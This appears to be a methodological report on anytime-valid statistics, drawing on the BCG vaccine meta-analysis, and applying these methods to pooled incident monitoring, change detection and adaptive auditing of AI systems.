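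Sometimes a meta-analysis needs no correction for repeated updating, even when it informs a decision. Ter Schure and colleagues give the example of five trials of tecovirimat for mpox, which researchers launched under a common protocol without waiting for one another's results. The outbreak ended and further trials became unlikely, so ordinary intervals were valid and wider ones would have reduced precision without any benefit. An AI equivalent would be a one-off comparison in which several developers agree to run the same test a fixed number of times and analyse the results once, at the end.

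Cochrane does allow sequential methods as a secondary analysis if the reviewers plan them in advance. It also allows them as the main analysis for a prospectively planned series of trials, where the analysts control whether more data are collected. For such a series, *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis* (Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues, 2026) advises collaborators to agree on when to do the analysis, and on anything that will trigger it, before they know any results. A consortium of AI developers could do this for evaluations, because it decides when they take place and how many runs they include. It could also fix the dates for analysing incidents, but it can't control how many incidents there will be or how much AI use will produce them.

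## How anytime-valid meta-analysis works

A consortium that doesn't know in advance how much data it will collect needs a measure of evidence it can update indefinitely. E-values are such a measure, and they are easiest to understand as winnings in a fair betting game. Ter Schure and Grünwald explain the game using the Covid-19 vaccine trials of 2020 and 2021.

### A fair bet against the null hypothesis

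In June 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told vaccine developers that a trial should show an efficacy of at least 50%, with enough evidence to reject an efficacy of 30% or less. An efficacy of 30% means that a vaccinated person has 70% of an unvaccinated person's risk. The null hypothesis is therefore an efficacy of 30%, and the alternative is 50%.

Suppose half the participants get the vaccine and half get a placebo. If efficacy is 30%, there will be about 70 cases in the vaccine group for every 100 in the placebo group, so the next case has a 70/170, or 41%, chance of being in the vaccine group. If efficacy is 50%, that chance is 50/150, or 33%.

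Suppose a casino takes bets on which group the next case will occur in and sets fair odds for an efficacy of 30%. A winning bet on the vaccine group pays 170/70, or 2.43, times the stake, and a winning bet on the placebo group pays 1.7 times. A gambler who suspects that efficacy is 50% splits €1 in the proportions expected at that efficacy, with a third on the vaccine group and two thirds on the placebo group.

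| | Next case is in the vaccine group | Next case is in the placebo group |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if efficacy is 30% | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Probability if efficacy is 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| What the gambler's €1 becomes | €0.81 | €1.13 |

If efficacy is 30%, she has on average 0.41 × 0.81 + 0.59 × 1.13 = €1 after the bet, which is what she started with. This makes her balance an e-value, a number that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The average can be below 1 because the null hypothesis also includes less effective vaccines. With an efficacy of 20%, for example, each bet would leave her with about 99 cents per euro on average.

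After each case she bets all her money on the next one, in the same proportions, so the factors multiply. Three placebo cases and one vaccine case would turn her €1 into 1.13³ × 0.81, or about €1.18. CureVac's trial had 83 cases in the vaccine group and 145 in the placebo group, which would have given her €1.84. The Pfizer-BioNTech trial had 8 and 162, which would have given her about €118 million. These amounts are also likelihood ratios. CureVac's data were 1.84 times as probable at 50% efficacy as at 30%, and Pfizer's were about 118 million times as probable.

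CureVac's cases suggest an efficacy of about 43%, which lies between the two hypotheses, so her balance barely grew. If cases had continued in the same ratio, turning €1 into €40 would have taken about 1,380 of them, six times as many as the trial had.

If the gambler had put all her money on the placebo group, she would have gained 70% with every placebo case but lost everything at the first vaccine case. Pfizer's trial had eight vaccine cases, so she would have gone bankrupt even though the vaccine was 95% effective. If the alternative hypothesis is true, splitting the money according to it makes the money grow fastest in the long run and takes the fewest cases, on average, to reach a given target.

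An ordinary significance test is also a bet, but a very risky one. Testing at the 2.5% level amounts to staking €1 on an outcome that has a 2.5% chance if the null hypothesis is true. The bet is fair, since it pays €40 if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. But after an insignificant result like CureVac's, the gambler has no money left to bet, whereas a gambler with €1.84 can continue.

### Why a high score is rarely luck

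Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that such a score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An analyst who wants a false-alarm probability of at most 5% therefore raises the alarm when the score reaches 20. The threshold is 40 for 2.5% and 400 for 0.25%.

Ville's inequality holds because the bets are fair. Suppose the gambler quits when she reaches €40 or after a million cases, whichever comes first. Every bet is fair given what has happened so far, so no rule for quitting can change her average, which stays at €1. Let p be the probability that she reaches €40. If she does, she goes home with at least €40, and if she doesn't, she can't go home with less than nothing, so her average is at least 40p. Since her average is €1, p can't be more than 1/40, or 2.5%. The same argument works for any number of cases, so the limit holds however long she plays.

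The argument holds only if her balance never drops below zero. If she could go into debt, she could almost always reach €40 by raising her stakes after every loss.

Ter Schure and Grünwald simulated 1,000 trials of a vaccine with 30% efficacy, each ending after 170 cases. The score was above 40 at the end of 0.3% of the trials, and at some point during 1.1% of them. Both figures are well below the inequality's limit of 2.5%, mainly because the trials stopped at 170 cases. One case can raise the score by at most 13%, so a gambler who reaches €40 has between €40 and €45 at that moment. A gambler who never reaches it eventually loses almost everything. For the average to be €1, the chance of reaching €40 in an endless trial must be between 2.2% and 2.5%, which is close to the inequality's limit.

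Ville's inequality holds even if nobody plans when to look or when to stop. *The Safe Logrank Test* (Ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers could even stop because their boss tells them to. A regulator could check the pooled score every hour, or only after a scandal, and use the same threshold. But the regulator has to place each bet before knowing the outcome. If analysts see this month's incidents before deciding how large a rise in risk to bet on for that month, the game is no longer fair.

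The vaccine example is unusually simple because its null hypothesis gives exact odds. A null hypothesis often covers many possibilities, such as different values of an unknown background rate. An analyst can then play a separate game against each possibility and report only the lowest balance, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* describes. That balance is an e-process, which means it is an e-value whenever the analyst stops.

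### Combining studies by multiplication

To combine two trials, the gambler takes her winnings from one and bets them on the other. If the first trial turns €1 into €8 and the threshold is €400, later trials together have to multiply her money by 50. After CureVac's trial, another trial with the same hypotheses would have had to multiply her money by about 22 to reach the threshold of €40.

On any date, the pooled score is the product of all the trials' current scores, whether or not the trials are finished. A trial with no cases yet contributes a factor of 1. If new cases on the same day multiply one trial's score by four and another's by five, the pooled score rises by a factor of 20, whichever trial the analyst counts first. ALL-IN meta-analysis, short for "Anytime Live and Leading Interim", works this way.

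E-values can be multiplied if each new one averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given everything that came before it. Independent e-values meet this condition, but independence isn't required. Researchers may therefore start a second trial just because the first looked promising, and may use the first trial's results to decide how to bet on the second. Accumulation bias does not invalidate the guarantee, because the new bets are fair regardless of why they were placed.

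Counting the same evidence twice does break the guarantee. If analysts counted every case in the vaccine game twice, they would square the gambler's score. Her score would appear to reach 40 whenever it had really reached 6.3, and the probability of that can be as high as 16%, instead of 2.5%. In AI monitoring, evidence could be double-counted if two developers reported the same incident, or if analysts treated related test runs as independent.

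When analysts don't know how e-values depend on each other, they can average them. A weighted average of e-values is always an e-value if the analysts choose the weights without looking at the data. But averaging doesn't accumulate evidence as multiplying does. Two e-values of 5 multiply to 25, which passes the threshold of 20, while their average is still 5.

A high product is evidence against the global null, which in medicine is the hypothesis that the treatment works in none of the trials. The product does not show which trials the treatment works in. One very high score can be enough to make the product high, but low scores in other trials can easily cancel it. For example, a score of 0.1 in one trial cancels a score of 10 in another. If only one trial is likely to show an effect, ter Schure and Grünwald suggest dividing the initial €1 among the trials, which amounts to averaging their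 scores.

### Anytime-valid intervals and what they cost

A score tests only one null hypothesis. To estimate a vaccine's efficacy, analysts can run a separate game against every possible value. A 95% anytime-valid confidence interval contains all the values against which the gambler has not yet reached €20. By Ville's inequality, she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20 in the game against the true value, so the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every update. If the analysts have each participant's data, they can permanently remove any value that an earlier interval excluded.

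Anytime-valid intervals are wider than ordinary ones. In CureVac's trial, the anytime-valid interval for efficacy ran from 17.1% to 61.6%, 40% wider than the ordinary one.

In their 2026 paper on ALL-IN, ter Schure and colleagues use anytime-valid intervals that extend 3.04 standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval, so they are 55% wider. Because intervals narrow only with the square root of the amount of data, an anytime-valid interval needs about 2.4 times as much data to be as narrow as an ordinary one. With very little data, the difference in width is even larger, which helps discourage strong conclusions early on.

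A test that can stop early makes up for some of this. *Bacillus Calmette-Guérin vaccine to reduce COVID-19 infections and hospitalisations in healthcare workers* (Ter Schure, Ly and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many infections are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a vaccine that cuts infections by 20%, with a threshold of 400. An ordinary test, carried out once, needs 1,069. The e-value test may need as many as 1,345, but on average it reaches the threshold after 874. Group sequential tests have a similar trade-off. A monitor that used e-values would therefore often warn sooner than a single analysis at the end, but would sometimes take considerably longer.

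The extra width of an anytime-valid interval serves no purpose if nobody will ever update the analysis. Using ALL-IN for the five mpox trials would have meant losing more than half of the data's value with no benefit.

### The BCG vaccine project

ALL-IN's first use on real trials began early in the Covid-19 pandemic. BCG, a vaccine against tuberculosis, seemed to strengthen the immune system more generally, and researchers in many countries started trials to test whether it protected healthcare workers from Covid-19. More than 20 trials were under way, many doing their own interim analyses, so one was quite likely to produce a false positive, and other trials might then have stopped and vaccinated their control groups. The *ALL-IN-META-BCG-CORONA Working Instruction* (2020), from CWI, the Dutch research institute where the method originated, gives the project's first purpose as "immediately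 confirming or negating the result" by pooling all the interim data.

A steering committee fixed the main choices on 29 May 2020. It set the smallest effect worth detecting at a 20% reduction in infections. It divided a total false-alarm probability of 5% between two outcomes, with 0.5% for infections and 4.5% for hospital admissions, and split each share equally between a test for benefit and a test for harm. The test for benefit against infection therefore had a false-alarm probability of 0.25%, which gives the threshold of 400. The threshold for hospital admissions was 44.

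The committee also decided which trials to include before it knew any of their results. Cochrane Netherlands reviewed each trial's protocol for possible bias, and representatives of the trials discussed the reviews. The project's statistician, who could see the data, stayed away from these meetings. At this stage the committee moved trials in elderly people into a separate meta-analysis, because BCG might help younger immune systems and harm older ones, and those effects could have cancelled out in a single product.

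Each trial team uploaded a file with one row per participant, and the statisticians calculated the scores for every calendar day on which someone had become infected. A shared dashboard displayed the scores. At first, only the people who uploaded the data had access, and they saw just the pooled score and their own trial's. The dashboard did not open until three trials were ready, because with only two, either team could have worked out the other's score by dividing the pooled score by its own. AI developers worried about revealing their results to competitors could use the same precaution, although it would not stop two of them from sharing their scores to work out a third's.

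The table shows the final scores for a benefit against infection. The last column multiplies them one by one.

| Trial | Infections | E-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 206 | 1.884 | 1.884 |
| South Africa | 172 | 0.097 | 0.183 |
| United States | 31 | 0.472 | 0.086 |
| Denmark | 63 | 0.274 | 0.024 |
| Hungary | 3 | 0.954 | 0.023 |
| Brazil | 20 | 1.053 | 0.024 |
| Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique | 80 | 1.982 | 0.047 |

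The main analysis covered the first six trials. The seventh was in a secondary analysis because antibody tests at the end of follow-up had detected nearly all its infections. The pooled score never came close to 400. The final score was 0.047, which means the data were about 21 times as probable if BCG had no effect as if it cut infections by 20%.

The Hungarian trial planned for 950 participants and recruited ten. It was too small to publish on its own, but the project could include it without changing the analysis. Other trials fell far short of their planners' hopes. The South African trial, for example, divided the score by ten. It would typically have multiplied the score by about 174 if it had found the 75% efficacy its planners assumed.

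According to ter Schure and colleagues' 2026 paper, it was possible to conclude by the end of 2020 that BCG had no relevant benefit. By then, only the tiny Hungarian trial had ended, with follow-up finishing on 18 December. The conclusion rested mainly on data from unfinished trials in South Africa, which had a wave of infections in June and July, and the Netherlands, where infections surged after the summer.

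This early conclusion is weaker evidence for speed than it seems. The steering committee had set no rule for concluding that the vaccine didn't work. Ter Schure and Grünwald got the date of December 2020 or January 2021 in hindsight, by finding when the pooled interval first excluded an efficacy above 30%. The plan's standard was 20%, and even the full data from all seven trials don't quite rule out an efficacy that high. On those data, the infection rate with BCG was 0.98 times the rate without it, with an anytime-valid interval from 0.76 to 1.27, which includes the 0.8 that corresponds to a 20% reduction. An ordinary interval would run from about 0.83 to 1.16 and exclude 0.8, so the wider anytime-valid interval prevented a firm conclusion here.

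More importantly, nobody could act on the result at the end of 2020. The daily scores show when infections happened, but the data often reached the statisticians much later. Some trials joined only after they had ended, and one data transfer agreement was still in preparation after two and a half years. In their 2022 report, ter Schure and colleagues acknowledge that the interim results "were never used" for strategic decisions because the data came too late. The trial in Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique recruited its first participant on 3 December 2020, just as the pooled data were becoming clear, and continued until June 2022.

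Ter Schure and colleagues think that sharing summary figures instead of individual records might have been faster but would have allowed fewer checks on the data. An AI consortium would face the same choice between incident counts, which are easy to send, and transcripts, which others can use to check what happened.

The conclusion has held up. *The Impact of Bacillus Calmette-Guérin (BCG) Revaccination on COVID-19 Infection* (2025), an ordinary meta-analysis of nine trials, found no protection for healthcare workers. The odds of symptomatic Covid-19 were 1.05 times as high with BCG as without it (interval 0.94 to 1.17). The project shows that pooling unfinished trials can point to the right answer early, although the people who needed that answer did not receive it early.

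### Limits of the guarantee

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed alarms, which depend on how much data there is and how well the gambler bets. The main BCG analysis had 495 infections, far fewer than the 874 it would have needed on average to detect a 20% reduction. Even if BCG had achieved that reduction, the score would probably still have been below 400.

A gambler who bets badly can miss a real effect even with unlimited data. Suppose a vaccine's efficacy is 40%, the null hypothesis is 30%, and the gambler bets on 50%. She overestimates how often placebo cases will come up, so her balance shrinks by about 0.1% per case in the long run. Her bets would make money only if efficacy were above about 41%. If she had bet on 40%, she would have needed about 1,300 cases on average to reach €40. Similarly, a monitor that bets on a doubling of incidents could miss a smaller rise,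 however long it ran.

She can protect herself by splitting her €1 between two strategies, one betting on 50% efficacy and the other on 40%. Her total is then always at least half of what the better strategy would have earned with the whole €1. If efficacy is 40%, reaching €40 would take at most about 1,550 cases on average, no more than 250 above what she would need if she knew the efficacy. She can also use the cases so far to choose her next bet. Either approach keeps the false-alarm guarantee, as long as she places each bet before she sees the outcome.

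The guarantee also depends on the right null hypothesis. The casino's odds are correct only if equal numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated people are at risk. Suppose some people drop out, and only 40% of those still at risk are vaccinated. With an efficacy of 30%, just 32% of cases would then be in the vaccine group. The gambler's money would grow by 1.8% per case and reach €40 after about 200 cases, although the vaccine was no more effective than under the null hypothesis. The BCG project avoided this by recalculating the odds after each infection from the number of people still at risk in each group.

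A monitor of AI incidents has no control group, so it would have to estimate the expected number of incidents from past rates and current exposure. If that estimate is too low, the score will drift upwards and eventually trigger a false alarm. Ordinary tests have the same weakness, but a monitor that never stops runs long enough for even a small error to trigger an alarm.

Finally, the pool has to include all the data available so far. For example, if the null hypothesis is true, each study might double the gambler's money with probability one third and halve it with probability two thirds, which is a fair bet. Out of fifteen such studies, five would typically double her money and ten would halve it, turning €1 into about 3 cents. If the ten losing studies go unreported, the other five turn €1 into €32, which is enough for an alarm at the 5% level.

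Data that arrive late or change afterwards cause a milder version of this problem. In the BCG project, trials sometimes registered infections late or reclassified them. Ter Schure and colleagues expected this to do little harm if it affected both groups equally, but acknowledged that it could raise the false-alarm rate somewhat. AI incidents have no second group with the same delays, so a monitor would have to allow for late reports when calculating how many incidents to expect.

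## A worked example: incident counts from four developers

Suppose four AI developers report each incident to a regulator as soon as it happens. The numbers in this example are invented. Each developer normally has 0.5 incidents a month, so the four together average two. On the day monitoring starts, the true rate doubles at all four, to a total of four a month. Incidents are independent, and the regulator knows the old rate exactly. Real data would be messier, so the delays below are closer to a best case than a forecast.

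### The pooled score

The regulator needs a score that grows if the rate has doubled and averages at most 1 if it hasn't. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) gives one for events that arrive at random times. Lindon and Kallus wanted to stop a product change quickly if it led to more crash reports or customer support calls.

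The score compares how probable the observed count is under the two rates. If N incidents have occurred and the old rate predicts L, the Poisson model gives a ratio of

2^N × exp(−L).

Each incident therefore doubles the score, and between incidents the score falls by a factor of about 2.7 in the time the old rate predicts one incident. If the rate hasn't changed, 2^N averages exactly exp(L), so the score averages 1 and is an e-process. As before, raising an alarm when the score reaches 20 keeps the false-alarm probability to at most 5%.

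If incidents arrived exactly on schedule at the doubled rate, the score would develop like this:

| Months of monitoring | Incidents so far | Incidents expected at the old rate | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 22.0 |

The natural logarithm of the score grows by 4 × 0.693 − 2 = 0.77 a month, and the logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the score reaches the threshold after about 3.9 months. Real incidents arrive irregularly, and the last one usually carries the score somewhat past 20, which raises the average delay to about 4.2 months. Five incidents in the first week would be enough for an alarm, but in roughly one case in five the alarm would take more than six months.

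A single developer has a quarter of the incidents, so the logarithm of its score grows by 0.19 a month. It needs 15.5 months to reach the threshold if incidents arrive at exactly the expected rate, and about 17 months on average. The logarithm of the pooled score grows four times as fast because the pooled score is the product of the four developers' scores. This depends on all four rates rising. If only one doubled, the pooled score would tend to fall.

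A related test, used for vaccines, gives a similar result without fixing the size of the rise in advance. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) calculates how long this test takes to detect that a harm has become twice as common. If monitoring ends once the old rate would have produced 50 events, detection takes, on average, as long as the old rate would take to produce 8.9 events. At two expected incidents a month, that is about four and a half months.

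If the rate rises by half instead of doubling, a bet on doubling takes about 41 months to raise an alarm. Splitting the stake equally between a bet on a 50% rise and a bet on a doubling, as in the vaccine game, gives an average delay of at most 18 months for a 50% rise and about five months for a doubling. Lindon and Kallus spread the stake over every possible rate, which guarantees that the score will eventually detect any lasting difference in the average rate.

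The regulator can adjust the expected incident count for exposure. If use doubles in March, the regulator doubles that month's expected count, assuming that incidents rise in proportion to use.

### The same incidents in quarterly reports

Now suppose the regulator gets the same counts at the end of each quarter, adds them up across the four developers, and judges each quarter on its own. At the old rate, they would average six incidents a quarter in total, and at the new rate 12. If the regulator raises an alarm at 11 or more, it would have a 65% chance of catching the rise in the first quarter after it happens, and would take 4.6 months on average to catch it. This is nearly as quick as the pooled score, but if the rate hadn't changed, there would be about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm over three years.

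To keep that chance below 5%, the regulator has to raise the threshold to 14. A quarter with 12 expected incidents reaches 14 only 32% of the time, so the average delay rises to 9.4 months.

The next table adds the changes one at a time. Every method has less than a 5% chance of a false alarm over three years.

| Method | Alarm rule | False alarm within three years | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
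| Each developer's quarterly report judged alone | 7 incidents at any developer | 4.3% | 23.5 months |
| Pooled quarterly total, each quarter judged alone | 14 incidents | 4.3% | 9.4 months |
| Pooled running total, checked every quarter | 12 incidents after one quarter, 21 after two, 30 after three, 38 after four, and so on | About 3% | 5.6 months |
| Pooled score, checked after every incident | A score of 20 | About 4% | 4.2 months |

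Pooling saves the most time, about 14 months. Accumulating evidence from one quarter to the next saves nearly four more. For example, a quarter with 11 incidents and another with 10 don't trigger the second rule, but their total of 21 triggers the third. Checking after every incident instead of every quarter saves only another six weeks. Exactly how much each change saves depends on the order in which the regulator makes them, but a regulator that made only the first two would get most of the benefit.

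In this example, anytime validity adds flexibility rather than speed. The third rule is an ordinary group sequential plan for 12 looks, and a plan with more looks would come close to the pooled score's delay. The general threshold of 20 is slightly too cautious for these data. An exact calculation shows that a threshold of 16 keeps the false-alarm probability below 5%, and using it would cut the delay to 3.9 months.

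There is still a good case for frequent checks, since they take little extra effort once the data are coming in. Silva and Kulldorff's *Continuous Versus Group Sequential Analysis for Post-Market Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance* recommends testing whenever new data arrive, and proves that for any group sequential design there is a continuous one that performs better. In the four-developer example, checking whether the score has reached 20 only at the end of each quarter gives an average delay of 6.4 months, compared with about five months for monthly checks.

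If each report takes two months to write and publish, the delays of the quarterly methods rise from 9.4 to 11.4 months and from 5.6 to 7.6 months. A live monitor avoids this extra delay. But if developers take two months to discover an incident, every method in the table is two months slower, including the live monitor.

Hospital data show how large the publication lag can be. Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, ran a sequential test on the records of 23,020 heart operations in Massachusetts and compared its alarms with the state's annual reports on hospital death rates. The state had found five yearly death rates too high, all at two hospitals. The test caught all five and raised one alarm that the state's analysis did not support. One of the hospitals had too high a rate for several years in a row, and the public didn't learn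 about the first year until at least two years after the data were collected.

A live test could have warned that hospital much sooner. However, Matheny and colleagues ran their test afterwards, on registry data that the state had already checked case by case. This checking is one reason the public reports were late. A live monitor would have to use unchecked data or wait for the checks. An AI regulator would have the same problem with incidents whose cause is still under investigation.

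### When the risk rises after a quiet year

The example so far assumes that the risk rises on the first day of monitoring, which favors the pooled score. Suppose instead that the first year is normal, with the expected 24 incidents, and the rate doubles on the first day of the second year. By then the score has fallen to 2^24 × exp(−24), or about 0.0006. It has to grow more than 30,000-fold to reach 20, which takes 13 to 14 months. After five normal years, it would take more than four years.

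This is worse than the 9.4 months of the simple quarterly rule, which starts afresh every quarter. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the monitor has become too slow to be much use as a warning. *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016) describes the same problem in monitoring surgeons' results, where a chart that adds up good and bad outcomes can "build up credit" during good years. If the surgeon's results then get worse, nobody notices until that credit is used up.

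The standard remedy is a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which never lets the score fall below 1, so a long quiet period can't delay a later alarm. In betting terms, somebody tops the gambler up to €1 whenever she has less.

But the top-ups add money that wasn't won by betting, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If the four-developer monitor used a CUSUM with a threshold of 20, it would raise a false alarm about every three years on average. Raising the threshold to about 350 lengthens the average time between false alarms to about 59 years and lowers the chance of one in any given three years to about 5%. The average delay in detecting the rise is then at most 6.6 months, whenever the rise begins.

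That calculation relies on the Poisson model. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a guarantee that works with any e-process. In one version, called Shiryaev–Roberts, the gambler receives a new €1 every month and starts a new series of bets with it, while her earlier bets continue. The alarm goes off when her total reaches a threshold.

If nothing has changed, all her bets are fair, so on average she can't have more at the alarm than she has put in, which is €1 for each month. The alarm goes off only when she has at least €700, so on average she must have played for at least 700 months, or 58 years. An e-detector is any running measure with this property, meaning that if nothing has changed, its average value whenever someone stops is no higher than the average number of periods so far.

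Each version is easy to update from its value last month, M, and the factor F by which this month's data multiply a bet. The CUSUM's new value is F × M or F, whichever is larger, while the Shiryaev–Roberts value is F × (M + 1). The Shiryaev–Roberts value is never smaller, so at the same threshold it never raises the alarm later. Shin and colleagues recommend it when nobody can calculate an exact threshold for the CUSUM. With a threshold of 700, the four-developer monitor would take at most about nine months on average to detect a doubling that begins at the start of a month.

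These guarantees are weaker than the original one because a false alarm will still come eventually and may come early. A regulator that wants to keep the 5% limit forever can divide a single €1 among all the future starting dates. For example, it could stake half on a rise that begins in the first month, a sixth on one that begins in the second, a twelfth on the third, and so on. Shin and colleagues point out that the delay then grows roughly with the logarithm of the time that has passed before the rise.

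The table compares these options for a doubling at all four developers. The figures for the divided stake are upper limits on the average delay.

| When the rate doubles | Original score, threshold 20 | Divided stake, threshold 20 | CUSUM, threshold 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.2 months | 5.1 months | 6.6 months |
| After one normal year | 13.7 months | 10.9 months | At most 6.6 months |
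| After five normal years | 52 months | 14.9 months | At most 6.6 months |
| False-alarm guarantee | At most 5% ever | At most 5% ever | One every 59 years on average |

The CUSUM or an e-detector seems the better choice for a permanent AI monitor, because nobody knows when the risk will rise. With either one, though, the advantage over quarterly reports shrinks. The best quarterly method in the earlier table took 5.6 months, but it also assumed a rise on the first day and would slow down after a quiet year. The simple quarterly rule with a threshold of 14 takes 9.4 months if the rise begins at the start of a quarter. The CUSUM saves at least about three months compared with that rule, plus the time the quarterly report takes to appear.

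All of these monitors depend on having the right old rate. If the true old rate had been three incidents a month all along instead of two, the original score would raise a false alarm after about 41 months. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* offers a framework for when both the old and the new behaviour are unknown. The monitor then has to estimate normal behaviour from early data, so a rise soon after the start would be hard to detect.

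Lindon and Kallus avoid the problem in another way, by comparing two streams of events directly. In their main application, some customers get a changed product and others don't, and they test whether the two groups' rates differ. A developer could do the same by giving a new model to half its users and keeping the other half on the old one, which would provide the control group that AI incident data usually lack. This would work for ordinary product releases but not for a risk that affects both models.

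### Ten types of incident at once

A regulator would probably want to monitor several types of incident separately, such as break-ins, deception and help with weapons. If it ran ten independent monitors with a threshold of 20 each, it would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% false-alarm limit equally among the ten gives each a limit of 0.5%, which means a threshold of 200.

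Raising the threshold from 20 to 200 raises its logarithm from 3.0 to 5.3, so a doubling of one type takes about 7 months to detect instead of 4.2, assuming each type has two expected incidents a month. If the two incidents a month are instead split evenly among the ten types, each has only 0.2, and detecting a doubling of just one type would take about six years. How finely the regulator divides its incidents therefore affects detection time much more than the stricter threshold does.

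If the regulator only needs to know that something has gone wrong, it can average the ten scores and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. The scores then add up to 200, so this alarm never comes later than the first of the ten separate alarms, and it comes earlier if several types rise together. If all ten types are likely to rise together, adding up the incidents works even better and brings the delay back to 4.2 months.

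*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) extends e-detectors to this problem and discusses different kinds of error. A regulator might want to limit the probability of any false alarm, the expected number of false alarms, or the share of alarms that are false (the false discovery rate). Limiting the false discovery rate makes sense if an alarm only leads to an investigation of one incident type, since a few wasted investigations may be acceptable. However, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that some procedures that control this rate over time use thresholds that keep rising, so a late change can take a long time to detect.

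### Events too rare to count

For very rare events, even a perfect test would be far too slow. Suppose AI systems cause a catastrophe once in 50 years on average, and this rate doubles. The pooled score would take about as long to reach the alarm threshold as the old rate would take to produce 8.4 events. That is 4.2 months for incidents that happen twice a month, but about 420 years for the catastrophe. A single catastrophe would only double the score from 1 to 2, far below the alarm threshold.

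If the regulator bet on a much larger rise, such as a hundredfold one, the first catastrophe could trigger an alarm if it came early enough. Kulldorff and Silva consider an alarm after one event inappropriate for vaccine monitoring, where a single adverse event may well be a coincidence. They recommend requiring at least three to six events before a signal. In one of their calculations, raising the minimum from one event to six increased the chance of detecting a doubled risk from 92% to 95% and made the test slightly faster. The higher minimum helps because ruling out alarms on the first few events leaves more of the permitted false-alarm probability for later ones.

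One catastrophe is reason enough to find out what happened and stop it happening again, whether or not the underlying rate has changed. It would be absurd to wait for five more. Hospitals already work like this. The *Sentinel Event Policy and Procedures* of the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, covers events in which a patient dies or suffers severe or permanent harm for reasons not primarily related to their illness. The Joint Commission calls these events "sentinel" because even one signals a need for immediate investigation and response.

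A statistical monitor is more useful for the smaller incidents that might precede a catastrophe. If agents cross the limits of their test environments several times a month, the monitor can detect a rise in that rate within months. But it can't establish whether such a rise predicts catastrophes.

### Tools already in use or development for single systems

Researchers have applied anytime-valid methods to individual AI systems. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reviews some of these methods and notes that no one had used them to assess evidence for governance.

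The method closest to a safety inspection comes from *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026). Auditors usually choose each test case based on the previous results and stop when they have seen enough, which invalidates ordinary statistical tests. With this method, the auditor bets against whichever group of cases looks weakest. The null hypothesis is that the system meets a set standard in every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of all cases. If she raises an alarm when her score reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most the usual 5%, however she chooses the cases.

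Zhou and colleagues tested this on simulated systems that answered difficult science questions from GPQA and were weak in chemistry. An auditor who knew about the weakness needed only about 15 to 25 answers to prove it. Auditors who had to find it themselves needed more, and they did best with a version of the method that spreads the stake over many starting dates, because finding the weakness can take several attempts. The method also worked on a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

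A second score tests whether the auditor's own strategy will find a weakness. If it reaches 20, the system has passed. This guarantee covers only that audit, and in the simulations weak auditors often passed systems that had a real flaw. Concluding that a system has no weakness requires assuming that the auditor would eventually find any that exists. Regulators should therefore be much more cautious about a pass than about a fail.

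Several other tools watch a system after its release:

- GLIDE's *Monitors*, part of a Python library, raise an alarm when a system's average error rate has clearly passed a limit that the user sets in advance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level.
- *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) is the basis for a second GLIDE monitor, which combines a few human judgements with many cheap automatic ones to detect problems sooner. It has the same guarantee.
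- Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, monitors whether a model's stated probabilities still match what happens. This also has an anytime-valid limit on false alarms, but it is much slower when only part of the data changes.
- *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) is designed for generative AI, where it is hard to know in advance what will go wrong. The monitoring team can change what it looks for as it learns from the data.

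GLIDE's standard monitor has the same weakness as the pooled score after a quiet year. The monitor averages errors over the whole history, and GLIDE warns that alarms take longer to trigger after a longer stable period. GLIDE suggests averaging only the most recent batches instead.

Developers and researchers can also use these methods to decide when to stop an evaluation. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* describes a system that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. It can stop as soon as the ranking is clear, while limiting the probability of any false claim about the order. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) apply an e-process to systems that keep revising an answer until a checker approves it. Their method limits the chance of releasing an answer to a task that the system can't reliably solve. The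 guarantee depends on a collection of earlier wrong answers that the checker scored highly, and it no longer holds if new wrong answers tend to score even higher.

Not every method for stopping early comes with such a guarantee. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that in tests on public benchmarks, the tool cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since a single rare success may be what matters in a safety test. But it relies on Bayesian credible intervals, which describe how uncertain an estimate is given a statistical model and prior assumptions. These intervals don't in general limit the probability of a false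 alarm when results are checked repeatedly, and AISI doesn't claim that they do.

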